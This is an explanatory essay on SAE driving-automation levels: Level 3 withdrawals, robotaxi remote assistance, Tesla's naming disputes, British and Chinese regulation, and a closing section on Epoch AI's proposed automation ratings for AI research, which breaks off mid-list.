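In 10 seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The median magazine reader in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken over with time to spare, but the slowest drivers would not. If drivers need 12 to 15 seconds to check their surroundings, 10 seconds is too short for that. The regulation best addresses the critics' concerns about sleep and slow responses, because the car checks whether the driver is asleep and stops itself if the driver responds too slowly. It does much less about fading skill, even though someone who has let the car do most of the motorway driving for a year must still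 drive competently when the alarm sounds.

### What became of the Level 3 cars

Honda was first to market, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021 with a feature for congested expressways. Production of the Legend ended within about a year. The fleet was too small to show much about takeovers.

Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) describes it as the first Level 3 system on sale to American drivers and reports that the company has temporarily scrapped it. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

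BMW followed a few weeks later, deciding to leave Personal Pilot L3 out of the facelifted 7 Series due in April 2026. It had launched the feature in the 7 Series in March 2024 for an extra €6,000. Personal Pilot L3 worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), both manufacturers seem to have concluded that Level 3 was expensive and useful in only a few situations. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had already shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

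None of the reasons for the withdrawals concerns drivers who failed to take over, so the withdrawals do not show that the critics of Level 3 who follow Bainbridge were right about people. They do show a drawback of the narrow domain that defenders propose, which makes the driving easier but means the car reaches the edge of the domain more often. S&P Global (2026) describes a feature priced at €6,000 to €7,000 that had limited uses, regularly deactivated itself and disappointed customers. Raising Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h did not prevent its withdrawal, because conditions and geography still restricted where it worked.

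BMW had said at the launch, in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, that Level 3 helped to improve both comfort and safety. But the consultancy TechInsights judged in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. That seems fair, because a car in a traffic jam at 60 km/h can stop in its lane without much danger if the driver does not respond. Stopping that way is much riskier at 130 km/h on an open motorway, where a Level 3 feature would be most useful.

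Mercedes-Benz has since turned to driver assistance. In November, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the company would begin offering a system called MB.Drive Assist Pro in some Californian cities that December. It steers, accelerates and brakes along a whole route, including city junctions. The driver has to supervise throughout, which is why the system covers far more roads than Drive Pilot did. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", a label that does not exist in J3016.

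Neither company has given up on Level 3 for good. According to S&P Global, Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was still too low to make it profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if that changed. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which is now the limit under Regulation 157. Mercedes is also testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, based on the S-Class.

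### What Level 4 requires instead

A Level 4 car may also ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, for instance where the motorway ends. This alert does not count as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on whether the person responds. If they are asleep, the system performs the fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

The system has to perform the fallback itself every time, because a feature that relies on a person in even a few situations is at Level 3. The last few situations may be the hardest to engineer for, such as finding somewhere safe to stop on a bridge with no shoulder or after losing the power supply for the steering. Designers can add backup power and spare computers, or limit the car to a slow "limp-home mode" while it looks for a place to stop. The car may briefly leave its domain during the fallback.

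J3016 allows the minimal risk condition to be a stop in the car's current path if the failure or the surroundings permit nothing better. It also does not count a failure against Level 4 if the failure is so catastrophic that it disables the whole driving system. In that case, a separate failure mitigation strategy may stop the car, as at Level 3.

Level 3 and Level 4 can be hard to tell apart from outside the car. A car standing in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on may be a Level 4 car that has completed its fallback, or a Level 3 car whose user did not respond. Regulation 157 makes them even harder to distinguish, since it requires the Level 3 car to stop itself. The difference is whether the manufacturer's safety case relies on a person to handle any of the situations the car will meet.

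### Help from a distance

Robotaxis have no driver, but their companies employ people who can help the cars remotely. J3016 distinguishes several remote roles, and a feature's level can depend on which ones it needs.

| What the remote person does | Name of the role | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice when a car cannot manage a situation, while the car does all of the driving | Remote assistant | Compatible with Levels 4 and 5 |
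| Stands by and must perform the fallback when the system asks | Remote fallback-ready user | The feature is at Level 3 |
| Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Remote driver | The driving this person does is not automated |

A feature that relies on a remote person for the fallback, even if only occasionally, is still at Level 3. That person must be receptive to obvious faults in the vehicle, which is difficult from an office because they can't feel a fault such as a burst tyre.

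Remote assistance can be substantial. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells it to proceed. Under the standard, this is advice because the car had stopped safely and then drove on by itself, even though recognising and classifying objects is part of the dynamic driving task and the assistant seems to have done some of it.

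Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, rejects the distinction. He argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that remote support staff are drivers "in a practical sense". He does not think companies should be ashamed of needing them, since he does not expect any system to operate without human oversight at the scale of millions of vehicles any time soon. His argument is strongest where a car cannot continue until someone makes a judgement for it. It is weaker when a collision is imminent, because an assistant who answers several seconds later is too late to help and the car has to avoid the collision itself.

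Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless lorries, and that a lorry will pull over safely if it gets no answer from them. Waymo makes a similar claim for its cars. The one exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

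Tesla goes further, saying in a letter of March 2026 that remote staff may drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph, to move it out of an awkward position. Whether this affects the level is debatable. Under J3016, a remote driver may collect a Level 4 vehicle that has already parked itself after a failure, and Tesla's staff might be doing much the same. But in Barbara Wendling's example, a system is at Level 3 if a person steers the stuck car past an obstacle with a joystick. The answer for Tesla depends on whether its cars can always reach a minimal risk condition without this help. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports with the American road safety regulator, one of them formally classed as a remote operator collision.

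### How often the remote staff step in

These details are public largely because Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. He asked how often their vehicles needed remote help, and all seven companies declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey accused them of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate.

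According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles a week. Human Progress, a website that tracks improvements in living standards, took this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help. It compared Waymo with the Chinese company Pony.ai, which had reported one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and was aiming for one per 30.

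The ratio rules out continuous remote driving, which would take about one person per moving car, but it doesn't show how often a car needs advice. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for roughly every 340 miles that the fleet drives. If each request took half a minute and the staff never paused, they could answer one about every three miles. Requests are presumably much less frequent, since staff need slack for busy periods, but the ratio alone is consistent with a car needing advice several times a day or once a month.

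Counting requests would not show how much the cars depend on people either. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that its cars often ask for advice when they could confidently continue without it, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The company argues that the raw number is therefore not material to judging the system, and withheld it as confidential. It is reasonable to argue that the raw number is a poor measure, but that doesn't justify withholding a better one, such as how often a car could not have continued without an answer.

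Delay matters more for remote driving than for advice. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a study suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph covers nearly nine metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. Because the car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, a late one should delay the trip rather than make it less safe.

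All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a suggested path when its own sensors show a cyclist in the way, but it has much less protection when the advice concerns the thing it was unsure about, because it has no reliable answer of its own to check the advice against. Although the mistake began with a person, the car was still at Level 4 under J3016 as it passed the bus, because it did all of the driving.

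## Disputes over level labels and proposals to replace them

A feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, so Tesla can sell a feature named "Full Self-Driving" as Level 2. Regulators and academics have argued for years about whether manufacturers should choose their own levels, and some have proposed schemes without numbered levels.

### How a feature gets its level

Manufacturers assign levels to their own features. SAE International says this is because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would identify a feature's level. Suppose an inspector rides in a car for a thousand miles and the person at the wheel never has to intervene. A Level 4 car should manage this, but a Level 2 car might too. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to test whether the system could bring the car to a safe stop after every kind of failure, anywhere in its domain.

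SAE leaves it to the manufacturer to assign a feature's level, because the manufacturer knows how it designed and tested the feature. SAE also expects the manufacturer to explain the feature's limits to buyers, for instance in the owner's manual. The level depends on what the manufacturer intends the production version to do. A feature being developed for Level 4 is therefore already Level 4 during testing, and SAE calls it incorrect to class it as Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising it.

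Letting manufacturers assign levels to their own systems works well enough for engineers who want to describe a design. It works less well when sales or regulation depend on the level, because the manufacturer then has a reason to prefer one level and is the only party that fully knows the design. An AI company that graded how automated its own research was would have the same conflict of interest and the same private knowledge.

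The levels are also unranked, and a manufacturer can't declare a fractional level or more than one level for the same feature. A feature for motorway jams, for example, can't be both Level 3 and Level 4.

### Plus signs and ladders

Manufacturers and journalists often ignore these rules. Mercedes-Benz uses the label "Level 2++" for its city driving system, and Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, uses it for Tesla's. Level 2 includes both features that keep a car in its motorway lane and features that drive a whole route through a city, including turns and traffic lights, and the plus signs help buyers tell these apart. In J3016, the operational design domain already covers this difference, but "Level 2 on motorways and city streets" is a clumsier slogan than "Level 2++". The plus signs also suggest that the car is nearly at Level 3, even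 though the driver must watch the road just as in any other Level 2 car.

Companies also treat the levels as successive steps. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei and aims to be ready for Level 3 deliveries in 2027. Issuing a permit for one level is a reasonable use of the categories, but setting a target date for reaching it encourages people to see it as the next step. The industry has not followed that order. Waymo went to Level 4 without selling a Level 3 car, and BMW and Mercedes-Benz launched Level 3 features and then withdrew them.

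SAE is partly responsible for readers taking its levels as a ranking. It numbered them from 0 to 5 and called the last two "high" and "full". When SAE International compared its levels with the German ones, it listed among its changes distinctions that allow a "step-wise progression through the levels".

Some writers mistake a level for an official approval. The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a policy report from an American think tank, describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving as "certified as Level 3 in a few cities". Manufacturers assign the levels, and SAE does not certify them. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) classifies the same feature as Level 2, with the driver responsible at all times. Under J3016, the feature can have only one of these levels.

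### Tesla and the California DMV

Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) since 2016. Both systems steer and control the car's speed but require the driver to supervise throughout, which puts them at Level 2.

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It then brought formal charges, in July 2022 according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* and in November 2023 according to the DMV. While the case was pending, California's legislature passed a law against giving buyers an exaggerated idea of what such features can do.

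At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers pointed in its defence to the many notices telling drivers to supervise the car actively. They also argued that "capability", then part of FSD's full name, referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). WardsAuto reports that Tesla also called "self-driving" an "aspirational" term and argued that the state had let it use the names for years. Tesla has long compared Autopilot to the system in an aircraft, which does much of the flying but still needs a pilot.

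The warnings are the best of these defences, because someone who has read them knows that the car needs watching, whatever it is called. The comparison with aircraft is also fair, but it depends on buyers knowing what an aircraft's autopilot leaves to the crew. The state's long tolerance of the names doesn't affect whether they mislead anyone.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla on both names. Electrek, a website openly critical of Tesla, quotes the ruling at length in *FSD false advertising case*. The judge held that Tesla had used the ambiguity of "Autopilot" to mislead, though the name was not plainly false, because a reasonable person could think that a car on Autopilot does not need constant attention. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable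 person would take that name literally. It had also called the sentence about "no action required" a statement of future intent, but the judge rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a notice of 16 December, adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer's licence. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, the department announced in California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would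 be no suspension.

Tesla sued the DMV anyway, in a complaint dated 13 February 2026. It asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, according to Konnath (2026), *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla argued, among other things, that the DMV had never shown that the names confused consumers about whether the cars were safe without a human driver.

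Tesla has since done better in a separate case brought by its customers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The ruling therefore does not decide whether the names are misleading.

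Germany negotiated with Tesla over the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised". Its transport ministry said on 6 October 2026 that the name was misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had offered in September to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and that Germany is supporting the company's bid for approval across the European Union. Apart from the name, Tesla's German web page is close to a translation of the American one, which still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

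The advertising still conflicts with the warnings. In November 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's self-driving technology "enables safer mobility" for older people, and Tesla featured a 93-year-old in an advertisement. The technology is a Level 2 feature, so it does not help people who cannot drive. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the fine print requires an attentive driver, and that the people who most need such a car may be the least able to supervise it.

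### What drivers infer from the names

A survey published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2019 bears on Tesla's complaint that nobody proved any confusion. Interviewers asked just over 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems then on sale, giving only the systems' names and not the makes of car. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

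The survey gave drivers only the name, so it isolates the name's effect but can't show what owners believe after they have read the warnings and driven the car for a month.

A later survey by the same institute, published in 2022, covered about 600 regular users of three systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. This slightly supports Tesla's position, because the highest figure belongs to a system whose name doesn't mention self-driving. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, which may influence their beliefs more than the name does. The three groups of owners may also have differed already. But the survey doesn't lend much support to relying on warnings, because large shares of regular users in two of the groups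 still misjudged their systems.

Electrek reports that Tesla's own polling expert in the DMV case also found that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. It does not give the poll's sample size.

### Whether declaring Level 2 avoids the rules

The argument over names is about what buyers believe. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman raised a different objection in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), arguing that FSD was not at Level 2 and that Tesla was using the label to avoid California's rules for testing automated vehicles.

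Those rules apply from Level 3 upward. A company needs a permit to test such a vehicle on public roads, and only its employees, contractors or designees may do the testing. It needs another permit to offer the vehicle to the public. A Level 2 feature needs neither. In 2021, Tesla was letting about 2,000 customers try a "beta" version of FSD in their own cars. The argument in JURIST goes as follows:

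1. Under J3016, a feature's level follows from the design intent for the production version.
2. Tesla described FSD as designed to complete trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, in almost all circumstances.
3. A system that does this performs both the dynamic driving task and the fallback within a broad domain, so the intent is Level 4. If Tesla expected drivers to perform the fallback, it would be Level 3, and the same rules would apply.
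4. A supervising driver does not lower the level of a test vehicle.
5. The beta was therefore a test of a Level 3 or 4 feature. Customers driving their own cars did not qualify as designees, so California should have treated the programme as a public deployment without a permit.

Tesla had told the DMV that its work would "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", and that the final public release would be at Level 2. Widen and Koopman replied that J3016 assigns levels by intent, not present capability. They also noted that the letters never clearly stated the beta's level. Their longer paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, urged state transport departments to reclassify the beta.

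The DMV condemned a sentence on Tesla's website as false advertising, and Widen and Koopman used the same sentence as evidence that Tesla intended Level 4 automation. If the sentence accurately described what engineers were designing, the cars were test vehicles without the right permits; otherwise, Tesla was misleading its customers.

Tesla's best defence is to say that it designed the current release for a driver who supervises, and that an unsupervised version will be a separate feature with its own level and domain. J3016 doesn't rule this out, because it was written for prototypes and finished products and doesn't cover a product that software updates gradually turn into something else while customers use it. The defence is stronger now than it was in 2021, because Tesla has told investors that FSD has 1.1 million subscribers, which makes the current release look less like a test programme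 and more like a product in its own right.

The case for a Level 2 label is weaker for Tesla's robotaxis. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the service runs in six American metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car has a safety driver, which Lambert attributes to Tesla not wanting to give the DMV the data it requires above Level 2. Elsewhere, Tesla runs cars without a safety driver. If the Californian cars use the same feature, SAE's rule about test drivers puts it above Level 2 in California too.

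Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, sees a general incentive for manufacturers to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems, which is dangerous if drivers then become less attentive. To reduce the benefit of declaring a lower level, Widen and Koopman (2022) proposed in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* that the law should distinguish test platforms from production vehicles and rely less on J3016. For the same purpose, Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US House committee that regulations for automated vehicles should also cover "Level 2/2+" features. That would remove the advantage of the label, but it would also bring many ordinary cars with lane-centring and cruise control under rules meant for far more automated vehicles.

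### A legal test in place of numbers

Britain has gone furthest in replacing the levels. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published a joint report in January 2022 after more than three years of work. They started from the question a court or insurer must answer after a crash, whether the person in the driving seat was responsible for the driving. Answering it does not require six levels, so the commissions recommended a single legal line between features that assist a driver and features that drive. A public authority would decide which side of the line a vehicle falls on.

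Parliament adopted most of this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government must also publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

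The first half of the British test resembles J3016, since it covers the vehicle's design and whether a person has to watch. The second half, which has no SAE equivalent, requires the authority to be satisfied that the vehicle can do what its manufacturer intends, and do it well. A car that crashed constantly would fail this test even though it could still be at Level 4.

The Act also settles who answers for the driving:

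- An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives and faces sanctions if it falls short.
- A "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who may have to take over after a transition demand. While the feature is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but must still see to matters such as insurance.
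- A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi trips.

Other countries have considered similar roles. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describe a model law from the American Uniform Law Commission that creates the role of "automated driving provider". The company in this role identifies itself to the state, declares that its vehicle can obey the traffic code, and is the legal driver until a person deliberately ends automated operation.

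The British Act makes it an offence to use restricted terms to market vehicles that lack authorisation, or to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself. A British court could start by checking whether the car was authorised, whereas the dispute in California over what "Autopilot" implied took years.

The Act keeps roles and domains. An authorisation has to state where and in what circumstances each feature may drive and whether it needs a user-in-charge, which is much of what a usage specification contains. The Act also gives the authority a hard job, since SAE considers it impossible to prove a level by testing, but the job is somewhat easier because the authority can demand the design documents, accept good evidence in place of proof, and withdraw an authorisation later. A company can still avoid the scheme by selling its feature as driver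 assistance and never applying. It would then have to stop marketing the feature as self-driving, which is a real loss for a product named Full Self-Driving. There is little experience to judge the Act by so far. In 2025, the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Describing what the person must do

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance chips and cameras, proposed another alternative in 2023. The proposal sorts features by whether the person must watch the road, whether they must hold the wheel and whether the car needs a driver. Mobileye argues that buyers can understand "eyes-on, hands-off" without a manual but need someone to explain "Level 2" to them.

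Smith's *Driving Automation Definitions* also describes the person's duties, but derives them from the SAE levels. At Level 3 you may have to drive "in order to maintain safety", and at Level 4 only "in order to reach your destination". The table matches the two descriptions approximately.

| What the traveller must do | SAE level | Mobileye's category |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and hold the wheel | 1 or 2 | Eyes-on, hands-on |
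| Watch the road, hands free | 2 | Eyes-on, hands-off |
| Drive if asked, to stay safe | 3 | Eyes-off, hands-off |
| Drive if asked, to reach the destination | 4 | Eyes-off, hands-off |
| Nothing | 4 or 5 | No driver |

Mobileye's categories separate two kinds of Level 2 feature that J3016 groups together. They also combine Levels 3 and 4 when a driver is present, so Mobileye adds a requirement that an eyes-off system be able to bring the car to a safe stop. This division may be better for a driver deciding whether to read a book, but a driver deciding whether to sleep needs the distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

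A description of the driver's duties is harder to exaggerate than a level number, because "eyes-on" contradicts any suggestion that the car drives itself. But the manufacturer still decides which duties to announce, just as it decides which level to claim, and the scheme doesn't check whether trust in the car is justified.

### Academic critics and the reply

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people work with automation, criticised the definition of Level 3 in a paper in *Cognition, Technology & Work*. They argued that a definition that relies on a person to take over must also cover the case in which the person can't do so in time, and they analysed ways to give the system more responsibility in that case. Regulation 157 similarly requires the car to stop if nobody responds, while J3016 still treats such a stop as optional.

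Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, in a 2020 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, objected to the levels as a whole. In their view, the levels present progress as a steady transfer of work from a human driver to a machine that eventually needs nobody. Real systems depend on maps, well-kept roads, remote staff and the behaviour of everyone else in the street, and none of these appears in the level. In the freeway ban, for example, Waymo's difficulty was with roadworks and police officers, and its level never changed. The critique is less fair to the full usage specification, because a domain can list many of the conditions that a car depends on, although it cannot easily include the people who keep the maps up to date.

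SAE International answers most criticism by saying that the levels only describe roles and imply no judgement about performance. Smith similarly sees a level and domain as the developer's promise, and leaves others to judge whether the developer has kept it.

This is a good answer to anyone who reads Level 4 as a safety rating. SAE also agrees with the critics about names, since J3016 discourages the term "self-driving" as too vague. But the answer is less effective against Widen and Koopman's argument. SAE lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations among the purposes of the levels. Once a law uses a level to decide which cars it covers, a manufacturer that assigns its own level has a large influence over whether the law applies to its cars. SAE can fairly reply that legislators should have added a way to check the level the manufacturer assigns.

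### The rules of 2026

Two sets of rules adopted in 2026 differ in how they use the levels. In June, the United Nations body behind Regulation 157 approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan led the work. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (宋, 2026) lists the manufacturer's duties, which are to manage safety throughout development, document why its product is safe, test it and keep monitoring it on the road. These duties apply to automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), and the list does not set separate duties for each level.

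China's mandatory safety standard, released in August, keeps the level numbers. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard applies to cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, excludes automated parking, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The standard uses the levels to determine which requirements apply and adds the safety requirements that J3016 leaves out.

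China's levels come from a 2021 national grading standard that took effect in March 2022. It closely follows J3016 but changes some of the names (天天值得买, 2026, *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*). Level 2 is "combined driver assistance" instead of "partial driving automation", and the word for automated driving appears only from Level 3 upward. This is a sensible correction, since SAE's name for Level 2 includes "automation" even though the driver is still driving. However, the new safety standard starts at Level 3, so it does not cover a system that its maker has properly classed as combined driver assistance, even if that system steers the car across Shanghai.

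## Proposals to grade AI research by automation level

No standards body has published an equivalent of SAE J3016 for AI research. The closest is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal that Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published in June 2026 through Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Denain, Kwon and Ho divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it they thought current AI systems did. By September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using the same six ratings to describe its own research.

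### What a single date or score hides

Many forecasts of automated AI research extend a trend line into the future. Epoch AI acknowledges that this works surprisingly well, but objects that the lines track whatever is easy to measure. One popular line tracks the computing power that goes into AI models. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, extended it five years, to the point where an AI could replace a researcher. Forecasters have to guess where that point is, because the graph doesn't show how much computing power it takes to match a researcher.

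Another measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would take. The *AI 2027* scenario extrapolated this trend to estimate when AI systems would become "superhuman coders". But METR's tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

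A list of tasks makes these trend lines easier to interpret, though it doesn't replace them. Epoch AI argues that when a benchmark score rises, "a task list tells us which parts of the job that improvement covers". Researchers could also use the list to track the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over and extrapolate that trend.

Two companies could predict the same date for full automation even though one still needs people to choose its experiments and the other needs them to fix failing large training runs. Giving each task its own level would show outsiders what each company still has to automate, and so what to watch.

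Economists already study automation this way, using O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes nearly everything an AI engineer does, so Epoch AI wanted a more detailed list for this job.

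### Sixty tasks and six ratings

Epoch AI sorted its tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. The fourth category, "Run", covers doing training runs and providing finished systems to the public. Its tasks fall into three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping the service to users reliable.

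Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task when AI might take over its parts at very different times. They split most finely where the work needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste. They considered arranging their list of tasks by stage of model development, but jobs such as writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

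The ratings run from 0 to 5, and Anthropic and others write them as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table paraphrases Epoch AI's wording. The last column illustrates the ratings with the example of an engineer responsible for a training run that takes several weeks.

| Rating | Who does the work | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nobody uses AI, or it adds nothing | The engineer watches the graphs alone |
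| AL1 | AI helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or write-ups, and the work stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI points out odd readings, and the engineer works out the cause |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer tells AI to trace a sudden fault, then chooses the repair |
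| AL4 | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, AI finds the fault and prepares a restart for approval |
| AL5 | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | AI restarts the run, and the engineer may read about it later |

The resemblance to the SAE levels is misleading. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, compares the ratings to the automation levels of cars and explains that at AL4 people only supervise. But under J3016, a person who has to supervise is still the driver, and the feature is at Level 2. This makes AL4 closer to Tesla's Full Self-Driving than to a Waymo robotaxi. AL4 still differs somewhat from Level 2, because a researcher can often approve finished work before it has any effect, while a driver can't inspect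 a maneuver before the car makes it.

The lower ratings also measure whether AI is useful at all, which J3016's levels do not. That is the difference between AL0 and AL1, whereas the difference between AL3 and AL5 is mostly about who is in charge. The ratings also have no separate question about fallback. If AI looks after a training run for a month and calls an engineer once because it can't fix a fault, the task might still count as AL5, since the definition allows "little" human involvement. Under J3016, the level would depend on whether the run could have stopped safely if the engineer hadn't answered.

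Epoch AI's scale is a better record of progress than the driving levels because its ratings describe what AI does now, while a driving level depends on design intent. A rating can therefore go down if a new model is worse at the job or a company stops trusting it.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites people to find better ways of assigning them. It also acknowledges deeper problems. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up dramatically. New tasks may appear and others may disappear. For example, AI systems that share information in other ways may never need to write a memo summarising their results. AI might also make progress by methods that look nothing like current research, in which case a list based on what people do would miss the most important part.

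These problems make "every task is at AL5" an awkward definition of full automation. A company could fall short of it because of a task that no longer matters, or meet it while people still did an unlisted task. The list needs regular revision, and anyone comparing percentages from different years would have to check whether the list had changed.

### Anthropic's figures for its own research

Denain, Kwon and Ho suggested that companies could classify their internal records by task. Anthropic did something close to this three months later. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each company report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power.

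Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quote the results for August 2026:

- More than 90% of the company's AI R&D work was at AL3 or above.
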